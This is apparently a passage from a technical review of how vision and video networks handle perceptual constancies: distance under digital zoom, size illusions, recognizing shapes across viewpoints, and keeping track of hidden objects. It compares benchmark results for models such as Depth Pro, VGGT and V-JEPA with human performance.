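In *Zoom In, Scale Out*, Noor and Arifin (2026) tested whether a network accounts for a camera's focal length by cropping the middle of a photograph and enlarging it to the original size, as a phone does when it zooms digitally. The result has the geometry of a picture taken from the same spot with a longer lens. Nothing in the scene has moved, so the network's distance estimates should stay the same.

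They summarized each network's response with an exponent, α. When the image is enlarged by a factor s, the estimated distance is multiplied by about s^(−α). An α of 0 is correct, and an α of 1 means the network treats a zoom exactly like walking closer. The table gives their results for 800 photographs. The last column applies each exponent to a point that the network first placed at 15 meters.

| Network | Information about the camera | α | Estimate after a 2× zoom |
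|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, small | None | 0.95 | 7.8 m |
| Depth Anything V2, base | None | 0.85 | 8.3 m |
| ZoeDepth | None | 0.61 | 9.8 m |
| Depth Pro, MoGe-2, UniDepthV2 | Estimated from the picture | 0.31 to 0.36 | about 12 m |
| Metric3D v2 | Correct focal length supplied | −0.07 | 15.7 m |
| Metric3D v2 | Focal length from before the zoom | 0.93 | 7.9 m |

The networks that estimate the camera's focal length do better, but they underestimate the zoom. When the image was enlarged threefold, their focal length estimates grew only 1.6 to 2.1 times. When given the true focal length, Depth Pro had an α of −0.03, so its error came almost entirely from its focal length estimate.

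The misjudgment is understandable because a photograph enlarged twofold has the same pixels as an ordinary photograph of a scene squashed to half its depth, in which a car 4.5 meters long is only 2.25 meters long. Object heights and widths look normal in both, so a network has to detect the enlargement from incorrect right angles or lengths. If that evidence is weak, a network trained to minimize squared error does best by estimating focal lengths close to those most common in its training data. Noor and Arifin corrected for this bias by moving Depth Pro's estimates further from the training average, which reduced its α to 0.04.

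They also conclude that Depth Anything V2 judges distance mainly from how large things look. This would make it the opposite of MonoDepth, which ignored size. But a zoom enlarges a car and the gap between its tires and the horizon by the same factor. A network that used the ground-contact rule with a fixed focal length would also halve its estimate after a twofold zoom, so we can't tell from this test which cue Depth Anything V2 uses.

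Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested size and vertical position as separate cues to distance. They rendered scenes in which the farther of two objects looked larger, or sat lower in the picture, and asked eleven vision-language models which object was closer. Both cues misled the models, and vertical position misled eight of the eleven more than size did. Both cues are reasonable to learn from ordinary photographs, where the clearly lower object of a pair was closer 76% of the time and the clearly larger one 58%. Qwen3-VL-8B often didn't use the depth information it had. When position was misleading, it answered correctly in only 43% of cases, although a simple decoder could read the right order from its internal activity in 99%.

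### Are the errors human-like?

People also make systematic errors about distance in photographs. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, had 742 people estimate distances in indoor pictures. The curve that best fits their answers puts a point 2 meters away at about 2.6 meters and a point 8 meters away at about 6.5. People also tended to underestimate the distance to things low in the picture. Among 64 networks, the more accurate ones shared more of the human biases.

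*Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025), a larger comparison by the same researchers, partly contradicts those findings. It covered 69 networks and added road scenes. The researchers first adjusted the scale and offset of each set of estimates to fit the true distances, then compared the remaining errors. The most human-like networks were moderately accurate, while the most accurate ones made errors more like one another's than like people's. How closely a network resembled people indoors was also only weakly correlated (0.28) with how closely it resembled them on the road. Training for accurate distances evidently doesn't reliably produce human-like errors, and whether a network looks human-like depends on the scenes and on which errors the researchers remove first.

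### Size illusions

Some illusions may be side effects of size constancy. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie across a pair of converging lines, like sleepers on a railway track, and the upper one looks longer. The standard explanation is that the visual system takes the converging lines to recede into the distance, so the upper line seems farther away. A more distant line must be longer to produce an image of the same length. Biscione and colleagues included this figure in their toolbox but did not test their 15 networks on it. They cite an earlier study that found no Ponzo effect in VGG-19, an older object-recognition network.

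They tested three other size illusions with their decoder method. In the Jastrow illusion, the lower of two identical stacked arcs looks longer. At the layer with the largest effect, most networks showed the human pattern, but some estimates were about ten times the true size. There was no systematic effect across all layers. Results for the Ebbinghaus circles were mixed, and one network with some of the most plausible estimates showed the illusion in reverse. Most networks did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change its apparent length.

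We can learn little about illusions from these results, because many of the decoders could not measure size in the test figures, and some even gave circles a negative size. Biscione and colleagues suggest that the decoders may have been too simple or had too little training. An earlier experiment found a similar problem in networks that were themselves trained to compare sizes. Zhang, Wu and Du (2019), in *Challenge of Spatial Cognition for Deep Learning*, trained four networks to pick the larger of two flat shapes. The networks were nearly perfect on sizes within their training range, but outside it the best network was right only 86% of the time. The task involved no distance, so it tested how well the networks measured image size, not whether they had size constancy.

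Even with a reliable decoder, a network's failure to show an illusion would be weak evidence that it lacks size constancy. The Jastrow illusion may come from a contrast between neighboring edges and have nothing to do with distance. Rhesus monkeys don't seem to experience it, but that is little reason to think they misjudge the size of distant objects. The absence of the Ponzo illusion would be more informative, but it could also mean that the network doesn't treat a few lines on a plain background as a scene with depth.

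### Is accurate depth enough?

Size constancy requires more than accurate depth. Rearranging the first equation gives H = hZ / f, so to find an object's real height, an observer also has to pick out the object, measure the height of its image and know the focal length. A depth network outputs a distance for each pixel and may never combine it with the other quantities to compute a size.

How the network arrived at the distance also matters. Suppose a network assumes every car is 1.5 meters tall, and we show it a toy car 15 centimeters tall from 1.5 meters away. The toy fills 100 pixels, so the network places it at 15 meters. If we then calculate the toy's height from that distance, we get 100 × 15 / 1,000 = 1.5 meters, the height the network assumed. This calculation would give the same height for every car, real or toy, at any distance, so the invariance is again the empty kind.

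On the zoom test, Depth Pro's errors in distance and focal length nearly cancel, so the width of an object calculated from its own outputs changes by only about 2% in a twofold zoom. This is consistent with size constancy, but a network that assumed objects had their usual sizes would do just as well.

An estimate of an object's size can also be correct when its distance is unknown. If the object stands on flat ground, combining the two equations gives H = Yh / y, which contains neither the distance nor the focal length. For example, an object whose top lines up with the horizon is as tall as the camera's height above the ground, however far away it is.

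To test size constancy directly, researchers could place full-size and miniature versions of the same objects at several distances, in scenes with good depth cues, and check whether the network's activity follows the objects' real size or their size in the image. Without the miniatures, a network could pass by recognizing each object and relying on its usual size.

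## Do networks recognize a shape from a new viewpoint?

At least one network can match unfamiliar shapes across viewpoints as accurately as people. It learned from groups of photographs of the same scene taken from different places. Networks trained on unrelated single images do much worse on the same test, but it isn't yet clear which part of the training makes the difference.

### One object, many outlines

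From the side, a mug looks roughly like a rectangle with a loop attached. From above, it looks like a circle with a short bar, and with the handle hidden at the back, it looks like a plain rectangle. Two images of the same mug from different viewpoints can differ more in their pixels than images of a mug and a jar from the same side.

A single outline also fits many shapes. A round plate tilted by an angle θ away from a distant viewer projects an ellipse whose height is cos θ times its width. At 60 degrees the ellipse is half as high as it is wide, and an oval plate with those proportions has the same outline when seen face-on. The observer needs to know the tilt to recover the shape, much as they need to know the distance to recover an object's size.

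Psychologists have proposed two broad accounts of how people recognize an object from a new viewpoint. In one, people store two-dimensional views of the object and compare what they see with them. In the other, which David Marr developed in 1982, people work out the object's three-dimensional structure. Irving Biederman proposed in 1987 that people find this structure from features that stay the same from most viewpoints. For example, a straight edge looks straight from almost anywhere, while the apparent angle between two edges changes as the viewer moves.

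It is hard to tell from behavior whether people use three-dimensional structure to recognize an object from a new viewpoint. Shepard and Metzler (1971) asked people whether two pictures showed the same object. The time people needed rose linearly with the angle between the views, which the experimenters took as a sign that people rotate a solid object in their minds. But Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* that many strategies that use no three-dimensional structure might work equally well. For example, someone comparing flat views might also need longer when the views differ more.

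### Networks trained to name objects

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested whether networks trained only to classify objects also show well-known effects of human and monkey vision. They turned each effect into a comparison between two distances. For people, they measured the distance between two pictures by how long it takes to find one among copies of the other, since a slow search means the pictures look alike. For networks, they measured the distance between the activity patterns for the two pictures.

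Their test of three-dimensional shape used drawings of two cuboids at different orientations. The drawings differ in a Y-shaped set of lines where three edges meet. Other pairs of drawings contained the same difference in lines but did not look like solids at different orientations. People find the odd cuboid easily and the odd flat figure with difficulty, so the difference in solid shape must matter to them. For each layer of a network, the researchers calculated

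3D index = (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is the distance between the cuboids and d₂ is the distance between the flat figures. If d₁ is 6 and d₂ is 4, the index is 0.2, which is the human pattern. A network that responds only to the lines should score about zero. VGG-16, the network they studied most closely, scored near zero or below at every layer.

The other tests used the same design. One tested whether VGG-16 relates a pattern to the surface it lies on, as when the stripes on a cloth bend with it. Some neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond more alike when a pattern and its surface change together than when they change in opposite directions, but VGG-16 showed no sign of this. Another tested occlusion. To people, a disk partly behind a square looks much like a disk beside a square, and quite different from a flat figure with an equal change in its lines. VGG-16 treated the change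 in the flat figure as smaller than the change caused by occlusion.

Four other object-recognition networks also failed these three tests, though all five shared several simpler effects with people. Such similarities need checking, as one result for an untrained network shows. In monkeys, a neuron's response to two objects together is typically the average of its responses to each one. The untrained network followed this rule perfectly, but only because its invariance was again the empty kind, with every image producing almost the same activity.

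All five trained networks were convolutional, meaning they build up an image from small neighboring patches. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, repeated most of the tests on 32 networks. These included transformers, a newer design in which every patch can draw information from every other, and networks trained on scenes or faces instead of objects. The table compares the two sets of results.

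| Effect in people or monkeys | Five object-trained networks, Jacob and colleagues | 32 varied networks, Rajesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirror images look more alike than up-down ones | All | All |
| Differences in length count in proportion to length | All | Common in convolutional networks; in transformers only after training on scenes or faces |
| Overall shape stands out more than local detail | None | Plain transformers |
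| Partly hidden shapes look like complete ones | None | Some, but weakly |
| A change in solid shape stands out more than the same change in lines | None | Some trained on scenes or faces |
| Pattern and surface are separable | None | Almost none |

The network's design had the largest influence overall and seems to explain why plain transformers give more weight to overall shape. Sensitivity to solid shape, however, was almost entirely absent from the 14 designs trained on objects and appeared only when the training pictures changed. That comparison covered just nine networks and counted any score above zero as a success, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of training.

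Newer networks may handle occlusion better. Biscione and colleagues found that their 15 networks, like people, treated a partly hidden shape as more similar to the complete shape than to a shape with a piece cut out. The networks were also more sensitive to changes in the features that Biederman thought important than to other changes of shape. Unlike people, they were not especially sensitive to changes in how an object's parts are related. These results come from the best layer of each network, so they may overstate how closely the networks match people.

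A possible objection to all these tests is that they show line drawings and simple figures to networks trained on photographs. Jacob and colleagues reply that people respond sensibly to such figures, often without having seen them before. That is a fair point about particular figures, but adults have seen many drawings. The tests also don't require a network to recognize anything from a new viewpoint, so a network that fails them could still be good at recognizing shapes that way.

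### A direct test

MOCHI, a 2024 benchmark by Bonnen and colleagues, directly tests recognition across viewpoints with odd-one-out trials. Each trial shows two views of one object (A and A′) and one view of another (B). Some objects are familiar, such as chairs and cars, and others are computer-generated abstract shapes. No object appears in more than one trial per session, so people can't rely on stored views from earlier trials. A network with only the empty kind of invariance would score at chance.

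The benchmark has about 2,000 trials, and more than 500 people supplied 35,000 answers. On a rescaled accuracy measure where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, people averaged 78%. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, reached 44%, even though the researchers had trained a small classifier on similar trials to read out its answers. CLIP averaged 29%, and masked autoencoders were at chance. Making DINOv2 thirteen times larger raised its score by only about 11 points.

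People had several seconds to look. In earlier experiments that Bonnen and colleagues cite, people did about as well as networks if they saw the images for less than a tenth of a second or had damage to the parts of the brain that combine information from successive glances. The single-image networks may therefore resemble a person's first glance, without the eye movements and comparison that follow.

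### A network that compares views

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested multi-view models on the benchmark. These models train on several images of the same scene to predict depth and camera position. The analysis covered more than 300 participants and about 25,000 trials. The best model, VGGT, scored 83.0% on the rescaled measure and people scored 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2-Large, the single-image network that supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28.5%. If guessing is right one time in three, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% of answers being correct.

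In *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), DINOv2 first turns each image into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. Each of the next 24 layers updates every patch with information first from its own image and then from all the images together. VGGT then predicts the depth at every pixel, the position and focal length of each camera, and where points in one image appear in the others. It learned this from a large collection of scenes with correct three-dimensional measurements. Its design contains no rules about geometry or objects.

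VGGT had no training in picking the odd one out, and its outputs don't include an answer to that question. Bonnen and colleagues obtained one from its confidence in its own depth estimates. In simplified form, the training penalty at each pixel is

penalty = c × e − α log c

where e is the error in depth (including errors in how depth changes between neighboring pixels), c is the confidence that VGGT reports and α is a fixed number. High confidence makes an error cost more, but the second term makes low confidence costly too. The penalty is smallest when c = α/e, so a network that expects twice the error does best to report half the confidence.

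This is useful for comparing objects because a second view improves depth estimates only if the network can find the same points in both images. When the images show different objects, VGGT has fewer matching points to use, so its errors should be larger and its confidence lower.

1. They gave VGGT the three possible pairs of images, one pair at a time.
2. They averaged its confidence over the pixels of each pair. Suppose this gave 9 for A and A′, 5 for A and B, and 4 for A′ and B.
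3. They averaged the two pairs that contain each image. In the example, A gets 7, A′ gets 6.5 and B gets 4.5.
4. They took the image with the lowest average, here B, as VGGT's choice.

This amounts to finding the pair with the highest confidence and choosing the image left out of it.

If VGGT did no matching, and some objects were simply harder for it than others whatever they were paired with, the method would pick B only when B was the harder object. That should happen in about half the trials, giving 50% correct answers, or 25% on the rescaled measure, which is far below VGGT's score.

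The model's internal activity also suggests that it is matching. Bonnen and colleagues chose points on an object by hand and checked which parts of the other image VGGT drew information from. In the middle layers, a point on one view of a chair was linked to the same part of the chair in the other view. When the other image showed a different object, the links were scattered. These are only a few illustrations, but Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic evidence in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*.

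The researchers used a basic fact about pairs of cameras. A point in one photograph could lie anywhere along a line of sight, which appears as a line in the second photograph, so the matching point must be somewhere on that line. A table of nine numbers, the fundamental matrix, gives the right line for every point. VGGT was never trained to output this matrix, but a small decoder could recover it from the activity at about layers 12 to 14. Links between matching points were strong in roughly the same layers, from 10 to 16, and the researchers showed that the geometry depended on these links by blocking them. VGGT was trained to predict camera positions and focal lengths, which determine the matrix, so it isn't surprising that it has the information somewhere. The researchers found that it gets this information by matching points.

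### Does it find the same trials hard?

VGGT's confidence also predicts where people make mistakes. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues calculated a margin by subtracting the average confidence for the two other pairs from the confidence for the pair that VGGT treated as matching. In the example above, the margin is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by margin. People scored 63.0% in the group with the smallest margins and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between margin and human accuracy was 0.83.

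The researchers used a different measure to predict how long people take. At each of the 24 layers, they found which of the three images had activity least like the other two. They defined the solution layer as the earliest one from which this answer stayed right. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials that VGGT solved earliest and about 4.2 seconds on the slowest group. Response time rose by roughly 31 milliseconds for each extra layer, with a correlation of 0.80.

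Both correlations are between averages of many trials, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual answers. When the researchers controlled for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between solution layer and response time was only 0.16, apparently because this calculation used single trials. The relationship is real, but the solution layer is a weak predictor of how long a person will take on a single trial.

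People and VGGT tend to have difficulty with the same trials, but they may still use different methods. In the 2024 study, Bonnen and colleagues found that people also took longer on trials where DINOv2 failed, even though DINOv2 is much worse at the task. Some pairs of objects are more alike than others, which makes those trials harder for almost any observer. People also move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes each pair in one pass. Bonnen and colleagues accept that the match in timing may reflect shared difficulty rather than a shared method.

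### What did the training supply?

The natural explanation for VGGT's success is that it trained on several photographs of each scene, with known depths and camera positions. Together, these show how each point moves across the image as the camera moves, so they provide information that a single photograph can't, such as how a chair looks from behind. To predict depth and camera position for new scenes, a network has to learn to distinguish changes in an image that come from the camera from those that come from the things in front of it, which shape constancy also requires.

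The comparison with DINOv2 supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because VGGT also adds many layers to DINOv2, and those layers can compare two images directly. DINOv2 processes each image alone, and the researchers then use a fixed formula to compare the results. How the answer is read out matters too, since the 2024 study got higher scores from DINOv2 by training a classifier. A better test would be to train VGGT's design several times on the same photographs, leaving out the depths in one version and the camera positions in another.

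Bonnen and colleagues tested three other multi-view models, DUSt3R, MASt3R and π³, and none reached human accuracy, so training on several views is not enough by itself. Skill at matching points doesn't fully explain why VGGT did better either. According to *Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (2025), DUSt3R first links regions that look alike and, over successive layers, shifts to linking regions that truly correspond. Its best links in indoor scenes were more accurate than VGGT's. VGGT's confidence may be a better guide to whether two objects match, or its wider range of training tasks may have helped.

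VGGT's training also gave it information that people don't get. It is tested on images alone, as people are, but it was trained with measured depths for the pixels and camera positions in a single fixed frame of reference. A child gets rougher information about distance and movement from two eyes, a sense of balance and the feel of objects in the hand, always from the child's own position. Bonnen and colleagues describe VGGT's signals as analogous to human ones and acknowledge that the match is imperfect.

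Nativists in psychology hold that people need some built-in knowledge of objects to learn to see them, while empiricists hold that general learning from experience is enough. Bonnen and colleagues take VGGT as support for the empiricists. VGGT does show that a network can reach human accuracy on this task without built-in knowledge of objects. But it was trained with the correct depth of every point, which children aren't given, so it doesn't show that a child could learn the same thing from a child's experience.

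### What the benchmark leaves out

The 2024 benchmark had 25 kinds of trial, but the 2026 comparison used only 21. The four missing kinds appear to be those with gray animals, chairs, planes and faces pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, such as a chair above a mountain range. In the remaining trials, the objects stand alone against plain white or gray, so we don't know whether VGGT can match a shape when most of the image shows something else. Leaving out these trials may also have made the gap between the networks look larger, because DINOv2 had come close to human accuracy on the animals and planes.

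The camera circled each abstract shape while looking down at 45 degrees, so these trials included no views from below or directly above. Most of the everyday objects were shown from random directions, which is a stronger test. All the objects were rigid, and VGGT was trained on the assumption that the scene stays still while the camera moves. A shirt or a hand can change its actual shape, and a network would need to tell that apart from a change of viewpoint.

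Each trial also has exactly one matching pair, so VGGT only has to produce more confidence for that pair than for the others, and never has to detect that nothing matches. In *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) gave VGGT and similar models photographs from unrelated scenes, copies of a single photograph, and random noise. The models still produced dense three-dimensional structure, often with apparent agreement between the views. Bratulić and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which VGGT inferred matches for points hidden behind something else. Those matches can be sensible guesses, but they mean that a detailed reconstruction does not prove that two images show the same thing.

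Paul and colleagues did not test the confidence comparison that Bonnen and colleagues used, so their results don't undermine VGGT's score. But the results do make it doubtful that VGGT could reliably perform the simpler-sounding task of judging whether two pictures show the same object. A test could present one pair at a time, with half the pairs matching, and apply the same confidence threshold to every object.

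The task also shows the observer all the views at once. Recognizing a cup from a new angle the next day requires a memory of its shape, and a reward model faces a similar problem when someone moves its camera. VGGT might do well on the benchmark by matching points between two images without forming a description of the object that it could use later. To test this, researchers could compute a description from one set of views, remove those images, and check whether the description still identifies the object from a new side. They could include mirror-image objects, which have the same parts in a different arrangement, to check that the description captures the whole shape.

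## Do networks keep track of objects that move or are hidden?

Some networks that learn from video can keep track of a hidden object, but mostly for short periods and in simple scenes. Several score well on tests modeled on infant research, though a network can do so without keeping track of anything.

Object constancy over time is the ability to treat something as the same object while it moves, changes appearance or passes behind something else. Psychologists have mostly studied one part of it, *object permanence*, the expectation that an object still exists while it is out of sight.

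This constancy bears most directly on rewards. When the light or the viewpoint changes, the camera still shows the cup. But suppose a robot's goal is to have the cup in a drawer. Once the drawer is shut, the picture is the same whether or not the cup is inside, so a reward computed from that picture alone is the same too. The system needs a record of where the cup went that stays correct while the cup is hidden. A belief-based reward, which is computed from the agent's internal estimate of the world state, is only as accurate as this record. A reward model has the same problem when it loses the camera view that shows whether the task succeeded.

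### How psychologists test infants

Infants can't tell us what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants see two similar events, one possible and one impossible. If they look longer at the impossible one, experimenters take this as a sign of surprise. Infants may also look longer at things that are merely new or eye-catching, so experimenters usually show them ordinary versions of the scene first.

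In a task devised by the psychologist Renée Baillargeon, a cylinder moves back and forth behind a screen with parts removed. *Emulating Human Developmental Stages with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that from about 2.5 months, infants expect to see the cylinder pass if the whole middle of the screen is missing, but that they take the heights of the cylinder and the screen into account only later. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that infants represent hidden objects by 3.5 months and have expectations about containers well before their first birthday.

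Networks don't necessarily learn rules about hidden objects in the same order as children. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network that learned three such rules at about the same rate, whereas children learn them one after another.

### Why one frame at a time is not enough

Most of the networks in the tests of color, size and shape process each image separately. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes such networks as tethered to their input. When a ball rolls behind a box, the next frame contains no ball, so nothing in the network's activity represents it. Two identical frames always produce identical activity, whatever happened before them. More training can't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the frame.

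People seem to keep a temporary record of each object they are following, which psychologists call an object file. It holds the object's position and properties and survives while the object is hidden. A network can do something similar if it has a memory that it updates with every frame:

new state = update(old state, new frame)

Memory alone records that the ball went behind the left side of the box. If the network can also predict how the state changes, it can infer that the ball should soon come out on the right.

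*Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) describes Loci-Looped, a network with a separate memory slot for each object. In one test, two objects passed behind a screen and only one came out. The network's error for the missing object rose slightly when the object should have reappeared, and rose clearly when the screen fell over and revealed nothing. Between those two moments, the network tended to represent the object as still behind the screen, although it had never trained on objects that disappeared for good.

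### How a prediction error becomes surprise

Most recent research concerns networks without such slots. V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers, and its predictor estimates the numbers for the hidden regions from those for the visible regions. The network never has to reproduce the pixels.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted the infant method to V-JEPA. They gave it the first frames of a clip, let it predict the next ones, and compared the prediction with the encoder's output for the frames that actually followed:

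surprise = average of |predicted number − observed number|

Suppose V-JEPA predicts 2, 5 and 1, and the encoder gives 2, 4 and 3. The differences are 0, 1 and 2, so the surprise is their average, 1. The researchers repeated this calculation throughout each clip and averaged the surprise scores. V-JEPA passed a pair of clips if the impossible one had the higher average.

V-JEPA passed 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, where guessing would give 50%. On two other sets, GRASP and InfLevel, it passed 66% and 62%. Untrained copies scored close to chance, as did a network that predicts pixels and two vision-language models of the time. Even a version trained on 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. But V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks at detecting changes of color, faulty collisions or objects passing through one another.

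The researchers also compared how well V-JEPA and people judged a private set of IntPhys clips, one clip at a time. V-JEPA matched or beat people on every property, and both did worse when the impossible event happened out of sight. But the 98% score is a best case, because the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the highest score for each property.

### From simple animations to realistic scenes

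*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,416 realistic clips. In every clip, something goes out of view, sometimes because the camera moves. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes direction or rolls straight on. Changing direction is possible only with the brick, and rolling straight on is possible only without it. A network that found changes of direction harder to predict, whether or not the brick was there, would get the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong, for a score of 50%.

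The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The main IntPhys 2 scores are each network's best from several runs.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98 | 54 | 55 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87 | 58 | 56 |
| Cosmos (video prediction) | 85 | 49 | 49 |
| VideoMAEv2 (fills in pixels) | 59 | 54 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (vision-language model) | 56 | 56 | 56 |
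| People | not given | 96 | 92 |

The people had the harder task, because they judged each clip alone while the video-prediction networks compared pairs. Limited memory may partly explain the gap, since V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time and objects stay hidden longer in IntPhys 2 than in the older tests.

A low surprise score doesn't mean that the network has no information about the event. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained decoders to read from the internal activity of several video networks whether an IntPhys 2 clip was possible, and they were right 55% to 68% of the time. The choice of decoder matters a lot. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41% with a simple decoder and 78% with one that could relate different moments to each other. The better score fell by 61 points when the decoder had only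 a single frame. (Some of these scores are so far below 50% that the scoring was probably stricter than a choice between two answers.)

### What raises the surprise score?

Prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to whether an event is possible. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a sphere falling toward a platform that was either solid or had an opening. The sphere either stopped at the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether the platform was solid or open. A single cutoff for separating possible clips from impossible ones was 81% accurate with the opening, 27% with the solid platform and 54% overall. Testing only with the opening would have made V-JEPA 2 appear to understand support.

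The researchers found other odd effects in a smaller version of V-JEPA 2. Repeating a single frame in place of the video usually raised the model's error, even though nothing happens in a frozen picture. Shifting the colors of a whole clip lowered the error.

Even when the impossible clip gets the higher error score, the extra error may come from a part of the picture that doesn't show the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the two clips' error in those regions alone. For a partly trained V-JEPA, scoring the whole clip and scoring only the marked region gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. By the end of training, the two methods agreed on about 89% of pairs. Another version, trained on video from cameras worn by three small children, passed about 80% of the continuous-motion pairs when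 scored on the whole clip, but only 54% when scored on the marked region.

### What remains of a hidden object?

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden ball. They showed it a simple animation of a moving ball, then withheld the strip of the picture along the ball's path and had the predictor fill it in. They compared the result with the encoder's output for two versions of the scene, one in which the ball continued and one in which it vanished, and counted the closer match as the network's answer.

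The mid-sized version of V-JEPA 2 indicated that the ball was present in 92% of scenes at the moment it was hidden, but in none about a quarter of a second later. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the network indicated that it was present in an average of 41% of scenes from half a second onward. Copying the last view would have given about 97%. When a box closed over the ball and reopened half a second later, the network predicted a ball inside in only 5% of scenes.

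A simple decoder could tell from the encoder's activity for the closed box whether the ball was inside, with at least 91% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The predictor made little use of this information. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the predictor fills a gap mostly from what is visible around the gap at the same moment. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, the mid-sized version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two sizes still lost it almost at once. These results come from simple animations, and a faint trace of the ball remained in the predictions even when the answer was "absent".

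The same experiments suggest that a network can improve on IntPhys without learning that objects persist, which casts doubt on what IntPhys measures. Under Xie and Alanwar's scoring, the mid-sized network started at 84%. Brief extra training on animations of balls in boxes raised the score to 93%, and the network then predicted the ball in the box every time. Similar training that did not teach networks about balls in boxes raised the score to 94%, but those networks still rarely predicted a ball in a closed box. Even training on animations in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame raised the score to 89%.

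### Reappearance, identity and swaps

A single score for "object tracking" can mix up three abilities. Suppose a guest drinks from one of two identical white cups on a table, and someone then throws a cloth over both. An observer with object permanence expects two cups when the cloth comes off. If the cups slide around under the cloth, the observer needs to follow their movements to know which one the guest drank from. If someone replaces one with a gray cup, the observer needs to remember the old one's color to notice the change.

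Liu and Lee (2026) tested whether models can keep track of which identical object is which in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* A ball goes under one of three identical cups, the cups change places five times, and the model says where the ball is. A second version uses face-down cards. In March 2026, all the existing models they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most were nearly perfect when the cups didn't move and the models only had to remember where the ball went, but they did much worse after a single swap.

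An older test made this weakness hard to see because some of the cups in its real videos of cup games were transparent or looked different from one another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the videos overall, but 31% on those with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap.

The task is hard partly because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left with middle and then middle with right puts it on the right. The same swaps in reverse order leave it in the middle. Liu and Lee proved that, if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, a standard network with a fixed number of layers can't solve the task for five or more objects in arbitrarily long videos unless it can write down intermediate steps. When they trained a model to write out the object's path before answering, the model scored above 90%.

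Newer models have largely overcome the problem on this test. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) reports 94% and 96% for GPT-5.5 on the two games, and GPT-6.1 solves both. Most openly available models still score near chance when they answer directly.

Detecting a swap requires comparing an object with a memory of how it looked. It also requires the other constancies, or a change of lighting could be mistaken for a new object. V-JEPA was good at detecting changes of shape in IntPhys (84%, against 52% for untrained networks), but not changes of color in GRASP. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small network's prediction error rose when an object suddenly jumped to another place. Hristov and colleagues found that color changes also raised this network's error, though nothing in the simulated world had moved. The network may have treated the recolored object as a different one, or the error may have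 risen only because the pixels changed. A better test would compare a change in the object's color with a change in the color of the light.

If an object passes behind a screen and comes out a different color, people may still see it as one object rather than two. Psychologists call this the tunnel effect. Peters and Kriegeskorte explain that it is more likely when the object looks similar before and after.

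### Changes that happen out of sight

Objects can also change while nobody is looking. A kettle keeps heating behind a closed door, and whether a goal such as "the water has boiled" has been met depends on that hidden change. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether networks that generate video account for such changes. Each of its 225 tasks starts a process, such as pouring water or burning a match, and then hides it by blocking the view, turning off the light or moving the camera away. Every generator succeeded on fewer than 10% of the tasks. In a comparison using Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process progressed in 85% of videos when it stayed in view and in 17% when it was hidden.

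In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in 9,600 videos from 23 generators. If the camera turned away just as a cat was about to jump onto a bed, the cat was often still on the floor when the camera turned back. Making a generator larger didn't reliably help.

Both studies used vision-language models to judge the videos. *World Observer* (2026) argues that these models can assess whether a reappearance looks natural but can't verify where an object really went. This limitation matters less for a video of a match that has stopped burning than for one of several objects moving around a room. Lu and colleagues also checked their automatic scores against more than 2,500 human judgments.

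### When the object is gone

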